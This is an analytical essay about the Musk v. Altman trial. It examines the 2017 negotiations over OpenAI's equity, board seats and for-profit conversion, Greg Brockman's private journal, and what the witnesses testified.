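Brockman was still bargaining, though. Zilis had guessed in August that he and Sutskever would each settle for a little over a tenth of Musk's stake, but the table gave each of them more than a fifth. In another September email (Exhibit 679), Brockman sent Musk a proposed cap table and discussed how much each founder could invest. Musk replied, "Guys, you are pushing too hard here. I'm not ok with this." It is unclear from The Verge's description whether this was the same table, or which part of it bothered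 Musk.

Even with a 51.2 percent stake, and ignoring tax and dilution, Musk would have needed OpenAI to be worth about $156 billion to get the $80 billion he wanted for Mars. In the summer of 2017 OpenAI had 55 employees, and Zilis thought the founders would be content to raise between $200 million and $1 billion. A majority stake made sense as a way to pay for Mars only if Musk expected OpenAI to become one of the most valuable companies in the world. He may well have, since the plan was to build AGI.

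Musk later stressed dilution in his testimony, and he had a point. If the company had issued new shares to other people equal to 2.4 percent of the enlarged total, his 51.2 percent stake would have fallen below half. To keep his majority, he would have had to buy many of the new shares himself.

But a majority of the shares might not have given anyone control. Under the proposal that Brockman and Zilis were discussing on 4 September, Musk would always have had three board seats or a quarter of the board, whichever was more, and "all the power" would rest with the board. One of them asked what power the shares would have.

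### Four seats out of seven

Sutskever suggested a board on which Musk had three seats and the other founders had one each. With three of the six votes, Musk could have blocked any decision but could not have made one alone. Shortly after midnight on 13 September, Musk replied that he should have four seats (Exhibit 686), which would have given him four of seven votes, enough to outvote the other three founders together.

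Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that "this will change quickly". Four board seats would belong to the first round of investors, in which he would hold a large majority. Ordinary shareholders would elect the other three directors, who in practice would be Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. The board would then grow to 12 people, or more likely 16 if it "really ends up deciding the fate of the world". The new directors would be later investors and independent people who understood technology and had good morals.

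All but one of the existing directors would have to agree to add any of these people. The table shows how that rule would have worked as the board grew if Musk had kept four seats.

| Directors on the board | Musk's share of the votes | Votes needed to add another director |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 6 |
| 8 | 50% | 7 |
| 9 | 44% | 8 |
| 12 | 33% | 11 |
| 16 | 25% | 15 |

Musk would have chosen four of the seven original directors, but his control could have ended quickly as the board grew. The first new director would have ended his majority, and the second would have left his appointees in the minority. However, six of the seven original directors had to approve the first addition, so two of Musk's appointees could have kept the board at seven, and him in control, by voting no.

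Two of the other founders could also have blocked a new director, but this would not have helped them much. Whenever the directors failed to agree on one, the board would have stayed at seven members, with Musk holding a majority of four votes.

The rule gave the others some protection. Removing a director also took all but one of the votes, so Musk could not have used his majority to remove Brockman or Sutskever from the board. Parts of Musk's email also fit poorly with the idea that he wanted to be a dictator. He did not expect to fill his four seats immediately. He called 25 percent influence his "min comfort level", and wrote that if everyone else they invited onto the board was truly against the founders, "we should probably lose".

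Musk may have meant all of it, but he was making a prediction, and Brockman and Sutskever had asked for a guarantee. His email set no date for the board to grow and did not oblige his appointees to vote for anyone. A clause cutting his seats from four to three after two years would have solved the problem, even on a board of seven, but Musk does not offer one in the September emails in the archive. Zilis told Birchall, in a message that Lopatto quotes without a date, that the founders would not move forward without a guarantee that Musk's control would end. "You and I can argue that's stupid all we want," she added, but they were holding firm.

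The difference between seven seats and 12 also explains some confusing coverage of the trial. Bloomberg Government reported that Musk would have had "virtually unequivocal control" of the company and the right to fill four seats on a 12-member board, but four of 12 seats would not have given him control. He would have controlled the company while the board had seven members, and 12 was a target for later.

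### The company Musk registered

In January 2026 OpenAI published notes of a September 2017 phone call in which Musk talked with Brockman and Sutskever about turning the nonprofit into "a B-corp or C-corp or something" (a C-corp is an ordinary company). Musk said he had never heard of a B-corp until Altman mentioned it. He wanted the result to be "essentially" philanthropic and to keep the nonprofit "in some form". He ended by saying he would work out the details the next day and start the process.

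A text from Musk to Zilis and others that month (Exhibit 691) fits these notes. He wrote that they should "get going on creating the OpenAI B Corp" because he had promised it to Brockman and Sutskever, and added that he had still not heard from Altman.

On 15 September Birchall registered a public benefit corporation in Delaware called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. OpenAI (2025) said in its April 2025 counterclaims against Musk that Birchall did so on Musk's instructions. The Verge lists the certificate (Exhibit 693) under the name "OpenAI, Inc.", probably by mistake, since that was the nonprofit, which had existed since December 2015.

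The registration is very strong evidence that Musk wanted a for-profit OpenAI, because he had someone create one, but weak evidence that he was trying to seize control. Musk's own text shows that he had promised the company to two of the men he was allegedly taking it from, although OpenAI's counterclaims described the registration as Musk starting to carry out a plan for sole control. Control of a new company also depends on how shares are issued and which directors are appointed, and the founders were still arguing about both.

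The registration also doesn't prove that Musk had abandoned the charity. He could cite the call notes to argue that he always meant the nonprofit to survive. That argument would not help him much against OpenAI, though, because its nonprofit survived too.

### The argument against an "AGI dictatorship"

On 19 September Brockman and Sutskever were close to accepting Musk's terms. They were considering their "final commitment", which involved a promise not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. They then decided they had made a mistake. At 2:08 the next afternoon Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, under the subject line "Honest Thoughts" (Exhibit 158).

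They began by saying they wanted to work with Musk so badly that they would sacrifice equity and personal control, and make themselves "easily firable". But they had not thought seriously about what his control would mean for the world if the company succeeded in building AGI, because planning for that had seemed arrogant.

Brockman and Sutskever argued that Musk's structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI. But during the talks he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, while also saying he hated being a chief executive. They took this as a sign that control mattered to him for its own sake, and they expected him to keep it as the company got closer to AGI, whatever he intended in 2017.

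Musk answered that Brockman and Sutskever's greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to build AGI, it would be "much more important than any individual". Losing Sutskever could have crippled OpenAI in 2017, when it was mostly its researchers, but a company that had nearly finished building AGI could let him leave.

They ended by pointing out that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that Musk himself worried Hassabis would create one at DeepMind. It was therefore a bad idea, they argued, to set up a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to, especially when they could set up one in which he couldn't.

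This is a good argument because it holds even if Musk was not lying. He could have planned to give up control and then changed his mind, and under his board proposal nobody could have made him keep to the plan. The guess about his character is weaker. Many founders want to be chief executive so that employees know who makes the decisions, and doing a job you dislike because you think it necessary is not obviously a sign of hunger for power. Brockman and Sutskever also did not describe the safer structure they had in mind, so Musk had nothing to compare his proposal with.

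They mentioned two smaller concerns. If they decided to buy Cerebras, they expected Musk to do it through Tesla, which had a duty to its shareholders rather than to OpenAI's mission. They also thought Altman had been a useful counterweight to Musk at the nonprofit, a role they were much worse at. They admitted they had been ready to sweep the question of long-term control "under the rug" while Altman "stood his ground".

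Even so, they told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgment during the talks, though they praised the depth of his thinking. They said they did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. Brockman and Altman were defending themselves together by the time of the trial, but in 2017 Brockman doubted both candidates to lead the company. This makes the email more believable as a record of his views, since he was plainly not writing on Altman's behalf.

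Brockman and Sutskever also criticized themselves for letting the prospect of a financial return two or three years away drive their decisions, and so not pushing Musk on control. "We thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" they wrote. They also admitted they had not told the full truth during the negotiation, because they were afraid of losing Musk and Altman.

Musk's side could use this admission to show that Brockman was thinking about money in 2017, but the money does not explain why he refused Musk's control, because it had made him more willing to accept it. The email does damage his testimony that absolute control was the one thing he could not accept, which makes him sound more consistent than he was. He called his objection non-negotiable in August, nearly dropped it in September, and then changed his mind at the last moment.

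### "This is the final straw"

Musk answered nine minutes later (Exhibit 157). "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw," he wrote. He told them they could either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding it until they made a "firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he was a fool paying for them to create a startup. He ended with "Discussions are over" and did not respond to anything they had written about dictatorship.

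At 3:08 he wrote again that this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table". Altman replied the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" OpenAI's 2024 post gives 2:17 as the time of all three replies, but this looks like a copying error. Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a separate transcription, also has Musk's first answer at 2:17, and the later times come from the archive.

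Musk's reply matches Brockman's testimony about the ultimatum almost word for word. It fits less well with OpenAI's claim that "we rejected Elon's terms". Brockman and Sutskever had raised objections and asked all four founders to meet that day, but it was Musk who withdrew the terms and ended the talks. His anger is understandable, since he had registered a company for them five days earlier and they were now telling him they had held back their real concerns all along.

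Brockman recalled Musk saying during the August walkout that he would withhold funding until they decided what to do, and Musk's email of 20 September contains a very similar threat. Brockman must have read that email many times during the lawsuit, so he may have mixed some of its wording into his memory of the walkout. Musk may also have just repeated himself, as he did with "I've had enough", which he wrote on both 28 August and 20 September.

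### From the breakdown to January 2018

On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit. She wrote that they knew they would need to guarantee they "won't go off doing something else". Musk replied, "Ok." That evening she reported that Altman was also happy to keep the nonprofit. But she said he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, found their messages "childish at times", and was taking ten days away to decide whether he wanted to work with them.

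These emails are useful to Musk because they show he had some reason to think the others were committing themselves. Within two days of the breakdown, his adviser had told him that all three supported the nonprofit and that two of them accepted the need for a guarantee. The others knew Musk wanted a guarantee, but according to Brockman they never gave him one.

Musk's next conditions, in October, included a promise from the founders not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. But that month he told a co-founder of Neuralink, one of his own companies, to hire "directly from OpenAI" if he liked, and said he had no problem with the co-founder pitching jobs to OpenAI's staff (Exhibit 719).

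Musk may also have wanted more power over the nonprofit than the two extra board seats that OpenAI described. According to Lopatto, he seems to have suggested that Zilis, Birchall and his chief of staff, Sam Teller, join its board so that he would control it. Zilis told Teller that she had not shared this with OpenAI. Lopatto does not date the suggestion, but it makes Musk's demand for control look less like a condition he set only for investing in a new company.

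The last important exchange came on 31 January 2018 (Exhibit 749). Musk predicted that OpenAI would fail and wrote that he could see two ways forward, a major expansion of OpenAI or a major expansion of Tesla's AI work. Expanding OpenAI would require far more donations and "highly credible people" on its board. He forwarded the emails to Karpathy, who by then worked for him at Tesla, and Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow". Musk passed this on to Brockman and Sutskever and said Karpathy was right. OpenAI's counterclaims quote the phrase as part of Musk's proposal without naming Karpathy, but Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* shows that the words were Karpathy's.

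Brockman's answer that night, three weeks before Musk said goodbye to the staff, is awkward for OpenAI. He told Musk that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground", and that to keep it they must "try our best to remain a non-profit". This falls well short of a promise, and in the same email he mentioned that people had a "very large appetite" for investing and that Altman was working on a new fundraising structure.

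### No record of the $80 billion

The figure of $80 billion does not appear in the archive's emails from July to September 2017 or in any exhibit described in The Verge's list. That list stops before Brockman testified, so the figure could still appear in a later exhibit. Its absence counts slightly against the story because the number was memorable and both Brockman and Zilis were keeping notes, though people don't write down everything they hear on a call.

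Two documents from that November come close to confirming Brockman's account. In his private notes, Brockman wrote that Musk was unwilling to give up on Mars, but he didn't mention a sum. On 9 November Musk wrote to Todd Maron that his Tesla stock award would all go to causes meant to improve the chances of "a good future for humanity", according to Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs's drafts*. Musk was evidently thinking of his shares as a way to pay for very large projects, which fits what Brockman remembered, but he didn't mention Mars or an amount.

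OpenAI first answered Musk's lawsuit publicly in March 2024, writing that he had wanted "majority equity, initial board control, and to be CEO". Anchorage Daily News' *Musk wanted control over OpenAI, emails released by the company allege* (2024) quotes this passage, which does not mention Mars. The earliest published version of his remark about Mars appears to be in OpenAI's post of 13 December 2024, where the company wrote that "on one call" Musk had said equity did not matter to him personally, and that he "just needed to accumulate $80B" to build a city on Mars.

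OpenAI repeated the story in its counterclaims of 9 April 2025, where it wrote that Musk had told Brockman and Sutskever he needed "the lion's share of the economic interest" because a self-sustaining colony on Mars would cost $80 billion. In its post of 16 January 2026, OpenAI repeated the $80 billion figure and added that Musk said he "needed and deserved majority equity".

The story was therefore public almost 17 months before Brockman told it to the jury. But the first version came ten months after Musk first sued and seven years after the talks, so it is still a recollection by people at OpenAI during a dispute with him. The figure is the same in every version, but the setting changes from a call in the 2024 account to a "tense 2017 meeting" in FOX 10 Phoenix's trial report, *Elon Musk sought $80B for Mars colonization, OpenAI president says in trial*. The reporter may have combined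 two conversations, or Musk may have said it more than once.

The later versions also leave out Musk's comment that he did not care about equity personally. Without it, he sounds greedier and less like someone raising money for a cause. OpenAI had little to gain by inventing a detail that flattered the man suing it, which is a modest reason to think the 2024 version came from a real conversation.

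## What Brockman's private journal shows

Brockman's journal is better evidence of why he refused Musk's terms than his emails to Musk, because he did not expect anyone else to read it. Some of it is also embarrassing for him.

Cohen reports in *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* that Brockman had kept the journal since 2010, typing it on his laptop because that helped him think. He told the jury he used it "as I was thinking through decisions or when very important things happened". He called the style "chain of thought", the usual term for the step-by-step reasoning an AI model writes out before answering. When OpenAI's lawyer asked what audience he had written for, he said he had written it for himself.

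Musk's lawyers obtained hundreds of pages of the journal through discovery, the pretrial process in which each side must give the other relevant documents. They questioned Brockman under oath about particular passages and made the journal public in January 2026. That March, a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give portions of it to newspapers and authors who were suing the company over copyright, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. Brockman testified that having everyone read it was "very painful", but that "there's nothing in there that I'm ashamed of".

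The journal is better evidence of what Brockman was considering than of what he decided. He would write down a plan and object to it a few lines later, so a sentence read alone can make him seem more committed to a plan, or more opposed to it, than he was.

### "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

In the journal entry that Musk's lawyers used most, Brockman wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon". He asked whether Musk was "the 'glorious leader' that I would pick". After writing that they had a real chance, he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In another passage, he wrote that accepting Musk's terms "nukes two things": "our ability to choose", although he thought they might be able to overrule Musk, and "the economics".

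The reports disagree about when he wrote this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dated both passages to September 2017 in its January order, as did Fortune (2026). Local News Matters dated the question about $1 billion to August. Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) gave 21 August 2018, but Musk had left the board by then, so the year must be a slip for 2017. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, reported that Brockman wrote it days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit.

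The entry most likely dates from 21 August 2017. Nobody else gives an exact day, and Cohen also describes an August entry about money and the mission, separate from a September entry about Musk. The passage on Musk's terms could belong to the September entry, because the court order has an ellipsis between the two passages and the founders were still discussing how to overrule Musk on 4 September. Atkins may have confused this entry with one from November, in which Brockman wrote about "making the billions" days after discussing the nonprofit's fundraising with Musk.

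The date matters because in August Musk was himself negotiating for a for-profit, and nobody was assuring him that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. The entry therefore can't show that Brockman was deceiving him on that point, though it could have if Atkins had the order right. It does show that Brockman was thinking about a personal fortune while he helped choose a new structure for a charity.

It also makes the date of the walkout uncertain. Brockman testified that he came to "a fork in the road" after that meeting, and according to Sherwood News he used the same phrase for the choice he was weighing in this entry. Either the walkout happened by 21 August, a little earlier than most trial reports suggest, or Brockman was already looking for a way out before Musk frightened him.

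Musk's terms would have been expensive for Brockman. With his 11.01 percent stake in the September cap table, OpenAI would have needed to be worth about $9.1 billion to make him a billionaire. If the four founders had divided their combined 84.23 percent equally, $4.7 billion would have been enough.

"Glorious leader" sounds like a joke about dictators. If so, Brockman was uneasy about one-man rule a month before he and Sutskever warned Musk about an "AGI dictatorship". This supports his testimony, because he was writing privately and could not have meant it as a bargaining position. But he asked whether he would pick Musk, which is a narrower question than whether anyone should have that much power. "Our ability to choose" also refers to the founders' own freedom, and could describe a wish to be in charge as easily as a fear of what Musk might do with AGI.

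### Before the meeting on 6 November

By November the talks about a for-profit had failed. Musk wanted the founders to commit to the nonprofit on his conditions and was also trying to persuade them to join Tesla. Brockman's long entry for 6 November, which became Exhibit 161, includes passages he wrote before and after a meeting with Musk. News reports often quote them together, so it is hard to tell whether he was planning what to say or reflecting on what had happened.

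OpenAI published long extracts from the journal in January to answer what it called cherry-picking by Musk. In Brockman's notes of a conversation with Altman and Sutskever, Altman wants Musk to stay on the board and "not go to war". But he also tells the other two that if they won't be happy with the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp". Sutskever has "some pref for b-corp" but could be happy in a nonprofit too. Brockman and Sutskever then had breakfast, and afterward Brockman wrote, "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp."

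Brockman next worked out what they could tell Musk. He wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that he did not want to say it, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He instead drafted a statement that they had concerns for the moment and wanted to see how fundraising went. He thought fundraising would go much better after OpenAI had demonstrated a robot hand and a program that could play Dota in teams of five.

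Musk's lawyers presented this as Brockman worrying about how to hide a plan. OpenAI says he was refusing to make a promise he might break, which explains this passage better. Brockman identified a statement that could turn out to be a lie and looked for a different one. He testified that he never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). That is consistent with his notes of what they told Musk in November, which say they wanted "to get more results in the non-profit and to fundraise there".

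Brockman's next lines are much harder to defend. "The true answer is that we want him out," he wrote of Musk. He could not see OpenAI becoming a for-profit "without a very nasty fight". He expected Musk to say, "correctly", that they "weren't honest with him in the end", because they still wanted a for-profit, "just without him".

OpenAI says the preference for a B-corp "was not a secret". It's true that Musk had spent weeks negotiating one with them, but that does not explain the words "just without him". Brockman expected that if they formed a company without Musk, Musk would call them dishonest and would be right. Telling a donor that you want to raise money for the nonprofit can be true and still mislead him if you would rather have a company he has no part in.

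The concealment may not have lasted long. OpenAI says that in mid-January 2018, about ten weeks later, Musk agreed to a plan to raise $10 billion by selling a cryptocurrency, which would have involved a for-profit subsidiary. If so, he knew by then that a for-profit was under discussion again. He had already stopped his quarterly donations, so most of what he gave after November was rent. According to the court order, this came to just under $10 million after he left the board.

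The entry mentions Mars in an account of a talk with Zilis, who had asked how they would "raise the billions in the non-profit". Brockman then wrote that Musk would not put "personal money on the line" and was "not going to give up on mars", though it is unclear whether this was Zilis's remark or Brockman's own. He wondered why not, if Musk truly believed AGI would come first and change everything. The passage suggests that people around Musk saw Mars as a competing use for his money, as Brockman later testified, but it does not link Mars to Musk's demand for shares.

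### "Morally bankrupt"

At the meeting, Musk told them that fundraising was "super hard". He had not expected to provide 70 percent of OpenAI's cash, and he predicted that donors who heard the founders wanted $10 billion would "run to the hills". Brockman wrote that Musk was still "super supportive of us trying". He thought the meeting had gone as well as it could have, and that if they succeeded, they would have "shown him that we can outperform him" at something Musk was great at.

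Brockman also wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from" Musk, by which he meant "to convert to a b-corp without him". He called that "pretty morally bankrupt" and added that Musk was "really not an idiot".

Musk's lawyers liked this passage because their whole case was that the defendants had stolen a charity. OpenAI points out that Brockman was giving a reason not to do it. In the same entry, he recorded that Sutskever felt "we morally should not be kicking elon out", and they never removed Musk from the board.

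The passage fits Musk's legal theory less well than it first appears to. Brockman thought the wrong was leaving Musk out. By that standard, a for-profit that included Musk would have been fine, but Musk argued at trial that he donated on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit. The passage is more damaging as evidence of Brockman's character, because OpenAI did go on to create a for-profit without Musk. Brockman's best answer is that Musk had walked away by then, which makes "steal" a much less natural word for it.

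A few days after the meeting, Brockman wrote in notes headed "our plan" that "it would be nice to be making the billions". He added that they had been thinking "maybe we should flip to a for profit". This is probably the worst entry for him, because he had just told Musk that they wanted to raise money for the nonprofit.

Brockman may have been referring more innocently to the money OpenAI needed to build AGI, which Zilis had also called "the billions". But people usually speak of "raising" donations and "making" profits. Given the August entry, he had probably thought about his own share of the profits.

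### How the judge used the entries

Gonzalez Rogers quoted the journal at length in her order of 15 January 2026, which rejected OpenAI's request to end the case without a trial. She wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive" Musk about keeping the nonprofit structure. She did not find that he had deceived anyone. At that stage, a judge must read the evidence as favorably as possible to the side that wants a trial, and decide only whether there is a real dispute for a jury to settle.

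The entries mattered mainly to Musk's fraud claim. Under California law, someone who makes a promise without intending to keep it has misrepresented his own intention, which counts as a fact. Private notes are unusually good evidence of intention, so a passage Brockman wrote to himself could help the claim proceed. OpenAI objected that the reassurances in late 2017 came after Musk had given most of his money. Gonzalez Rogers answered that the timing affected how much he had lost and whether he had sued in time, but that the statements could still be fraudulent.

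Musk also had to show that he had believed the reassurances. He had testified that in 2017 he "started to suspect that he was being swindled", and OpenAI said this proved he had not believed them. Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury should decide, because the founders had kept reassuring him and he had kept paying for the office. She also left the jury to decide whether the fraud claim was too late, which it would be if Musk had discovered the alleged fraud, or should have, before August 2021.

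When she analyzed the fraud claim, Gonzalez Rogers made Brockman's words look worse by shortening them. She wrote that he could not say he was committed to the nonprofit because saying so would be "a lie", but left out his condition that they might be forming a B-corp three months later. She had quoted the full sentence earlier in the order, so she was probably just being brief. She also wrote that Musk had insisted throughout the 2017 talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor", but those words come from the September phone call in which he discussed turning the nonprofit into a B-corp or C-corp. OpenAI's complaint about missing context was reasonable here, though self-serving.

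OpenAI was selective too. Its reply, published the day after the order, doesn't mention the question about $1 billion, and the 6 November extracts it printed omit text from the middle.

The journal was only one reason the case reached a jury. Gonzalez Rogers allowed the charitable trust claim to proceed because Musk had testified that he attached two conditions to his gifts, and she did not cite the journal in that part of her analysis. The fraud claim was no longer part of the case when the jury heard evidence. Musk's lawyers still used the journal at trial, mostly to argue that Brockman had wanted to get rich.

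### The other $29 billion

On 4 May Musk's lawyer Molo asked Brockman about his nearly $30 billion stake, for which he had paid nothing, and then about the $1 billion figure in his journal. Brockman said a billion dollars would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Molo pointed out that he had received about 30 times that. He had Brockman confirm that he owed the nonprofit fiduciary duties, a legal obligation to put its interests ahead of his own, and asked whether he had given back the extra $29 billion.

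Local News Matters reported that Brockman struggled to answer and finally conceded that he had not, and called the exchange Molo's strongest moment. According to Sherwood News, Brockman also said he had asked Altman how to donate his money and was told he would hear back. The site's reporter saw Altman pulling his blazer over part of his face.

Brockman testified that his financial interests still came second to the nonprofit's mission, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. He also argued that the for-profit had made the nonprofit one of the best-funded charities in the world, with a stake worth as much as $200 billion.

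Molo's question was more dramatic than informative about Brockman's motives in 2017. A $30 billion stake is about 3.5 percent of OpenAI at its $852 billion valuation. Brockman could not have known in 2017 that the company would ever be worth that much, and his large fortune does not prove that he set out to make one. Keeping the money isn't obviously a breach of duty either, since an officer of a charity's subsidiary does not normally have to hand back his pay.

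The stake was more relevant to whether Brockman should have received it at all. The Information reported that Musk's side contrasted it with the rule against private gain in OpenAI's founding documents, an argument that doesn't depend on what Brockman was hoping for in August 2017. Estimates of the stake's value vary by source. By September 2026, Forbes put his whole fortune at $25.5 billion, according to *Chi è Greg Brockman, il cofondatore di OpenAI* (Park, 2026).

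Molo was more effective when he asked about a much smaller sum. In 2015 Brockman had emailed Marissa Mayer, then chief executive of Yahoo, to ask for a donation, and told her that he would give $100,000 himself. He never did. "You lied?" Molo asked, and Brockman disputed the word. He may well have meant to pay when he wrote the email. But he had used a promise he didn't keep to encourage someone else to give, which is awkward for a witness who says the mission came first.

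Under Molo's questioning, Brockman also agreed that Musk had given OpenAI more than money. Musk had helped with work visas and called people OpenAI wanted to hire. In June 2017 Brockman thanked him for contacting Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about access to 10,000 Nvidia processors for the Dota project. Musk thus helped get computing power for the project that, by Brockman's account, convinced the founders they needed a company.

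### Cerebras, CoreWeave and Altman's family office

Brockman also owned stakes in companies that did business with OpenAI. The Verge lists the chip startup Cerebras, the computing-power provider CoreWeave, the payments company Stripe and the fusion company Helion Energy. His Stripe stake has an innocent explanation, since he was one of the company's first employees.

Brockman's stakes in Cerebras and CoreWeave are more troubling, because OpenAI made deals with both companies and he benefited financially. Sherwood News reported that he told Molo he had been involved in the discussions and believed he had disclosed his stakes to Zilis, who was then on OpenAI's board. He acknowledged that he had no proof he ever told Musk. If he did tell Zilis, he told a director, which is normally the right thing to do. Telling Musk would have mattered only while Musk was still involved with OpenAI.

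The reports do not say when Brockman bought his stake in Cerebras. If he already owned shares in 2017, when the founders were discussing a merger with Cerebras, he had a personal financial interest in the merger. If he bought them later, the stake has no bearing on why he refused Musk.

The Verge also reported that Brockman had a 1 percent stake in Altman's family office, the private firm that manages Altman's investments. The date matters because an early stake would have given Brockman a reason to prefer Altman as chief executive. But in September 2017, he and Sutskever emailed Altman, copying Musk, to say that they could not fully trust Altman's judgment. Brockman would have been unlikely to write this if Altman had bought his loyalty.

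### How he came across

Reporters disagreed about how well Brockman testified. Local News Matters called him "generally calm and precise", although he gave Molo an opening by saying, "I still don't understand what I am being sued for." The Verge was much harsher, and thought only the journal had helped Musk's case more than Brockman had. When Molo read documents aloud, Brockman corrected him for skipping even "a" or "the", and he repeatedly asked to see passages in context.

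Brockman had a reason to be careful in his testimony. His note about a lie had already looked worse in the judge's order because one condition was missing. But he was just as evasive about the $29 billion, where context could not help him much.

### Did he refuse Musk for the money?

Musk's side argued that Brockman wanted to share control because it would make him richer. The passage about "the economics" is the best evidence for this, since Brockman counted the money as one of two things that Musk's terms would destroy. He had no reason to exaggerate his greed in a private note, so nobody who has seen it can reasonably deny that money played a part.

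But within weeks of writing about his first billion, Brockman had offered Musk a majority of the shares and nearly agreed to give him control as well. By his own account in the 20 September email, money was by then motivating him to make a deal with Musk, whatever its effect had been in August.

His list of options from 6 November is also hard to explain by money alone. He put a B-corp with an "appropriate control structure" first, a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding" second, and "us quitting and doing our own thing" last. He and Sutskever could have owned a large share of their own startup, but they would have owned nothing in the nonprofit. Someone who cared mainly about his equity would probably have put the startup higher, although he might have worried that it would fail without OpenAI's staff and reputation.

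In the same entry he wrote that they would have preferred the B-corp, "but we prefer the non-profit to tesla". The non-profit's funding was uncertain, while joining Tesla could have brought him shares in a public company and a budget he did not have to raise, but it would also have put him under Musk.

That ranking is good evidence that control mattered to Brockman apart from the money, but it doesn't show that he was thinking mainly of humanity. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that he told the jury nobody should have "full and absolute control over OpenAI". But in his journal he more often sounds like a 2017 startup founder who is tired of a domineering backer and wants to prove he can manage without him. "We want him out" and the wish to "outperform him" are about Musk personally, and would make sense even if OpenAI had been building something harmless.

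The "glorious leader" line and the demand for an appropriate control structure fit the principle Brockman described in court, and he wrote both before there was a lawsuit to win. The question about $1 billion suggests a financial motive, and the line about making the billions probably does too. The sentence about Musk's terms suggests both principle and money. Brockman told the jury that the mission was his "primary motivation", which may be true, but it leaves out how much he also wanted to be rich and to be rid of Musk.

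## What Musk and the other witnesses said

All five people at the center of the 2017 talks testified at the trial, and they agreed on more than the lawyers' speeches suggested. Musk, Altman and Sutskever each confirmed that Musk had asked for most of the shares and control of the board, at least at first. But in the main reports of the trial, only Brockman told the jury about the $80 billion for Mars or Musk storming around a table.

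### Why Musk wanted a majority

Musk was the first witness and testified over three days from 28 April. He said he wanted most of the proposed for-profit because he "needed to make sure it would go in the right direction" and was providing most of the capital, according to *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle*.

Musk's money was a good reason to give him a lot of equity, since investors normally receive shares in proportion to what they invest. His wish to steer the company in the right direction was a reason to give him control only if the others trusted his idea of the right direction. Musk responded to that worry by saying his control would be diluted, but under his own board proposal, his appointees could have delayed the dilution indefinitely.

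Musk was vaguer about who would have run the company. He thought he and Altman had discussed being co-chairs, but when asked about the title of chief executive, he said, "I don't recall." That is surprising, because Brockman and Sutskever had complained at length about Musk's insistence on the title in their email of 20 September 2017, and he answered it within minutes. According to Wang, Brockman testified that Musk at first seemed open to Altman having the job, then said people "needed to know he was in charge". OpenAI wrote in its January post that Musk had asked the others to check references with people who had worked closely with him. One of those people mentioned that Musk tended to vilify anyone who quit his companies.

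Musk blamed Altman for the collapse of the talks, saying Altman had supported his proposal at first and then persuaded Brockman and Sutskever to oppose it. He may be partly right, since the two men credited Altman in their September email with refusing to give way on control. But they also doubted Altman's judgment, so they were not simply following his instructions.

Musk told the jury that "they had gone back on what they had agreed on previously," according to Bloomberg Government. He said he came to think they really wanted a for-profit in which they had "as much shareholder ownership as possible". Brockman's journal question about reaching $1 billion somewhat supports this, but the cap table in which they offered Musk a majority supports it much less.

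Musk also said of the free Teslas, "To be fair, I paid full price," and people in the courtroom laughed. His remark doesn't answer Brockman's suspicion that the cars were meant to soften up the recipients, but it means Musk spent his own money on them.

### What Musk says he was promised

Musk acknowledged that he had known about early conversations on a for-profit structure. He said Altman had assured him at the time that OpenAI would not convert to one, Quartz (2026) reported. He said he was at first excited about his co-founders, then lost confidence in them, and in late 2022 came to believe they were betraying their promise.

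Musk told the jury that he had nothing against for-profit AI companies, only against turning a nonprofit into one, which he called "having your cake and eating it too". He had also testified that OpenAI would not be breaking its agreements with him as long as it capped its investors' profits. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reports that when Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, raised this on 30 April, Musk replied, "It depends on how high".

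This makes his position more consistent with what he did in 2017, when he negotiated for a company but wanted the nonprofit to survive in some form. It also makes the promise less definite than a ban on any for-profit, because a limit on investors' earnings needs a number, and Musk did not claim that the founders had agreed on one.

Musk had given up any personal claim to the money, but he still had a large interest in winning. His AI company, xAI, competes with OpenAI and is now part of SpaceX, his rocket company. Both SpaceX and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a verdict for Musk could have derailed OpenAI's sale.

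### Nobody seems to have asked him about Mars

None of the main reports of Musk's testimony mentions a question about the $80 billion or the walkout. He left the stand several days before Brockman told the jury about either, so he could not respond to that testimony while on the stand. But OpenAI had been publishing the Mars story since December 2024, so Savitt could have asked him about it.

Savitt may have had a tactical reason not to ask Musk about the $80 billion. He could confront Musk with an email about the four board seats but seems to have had no document about the $80 billion. If Musk had denied it, Savitt would have had nothing to show the jury, and the denial would have been on the record before Brockman testified.

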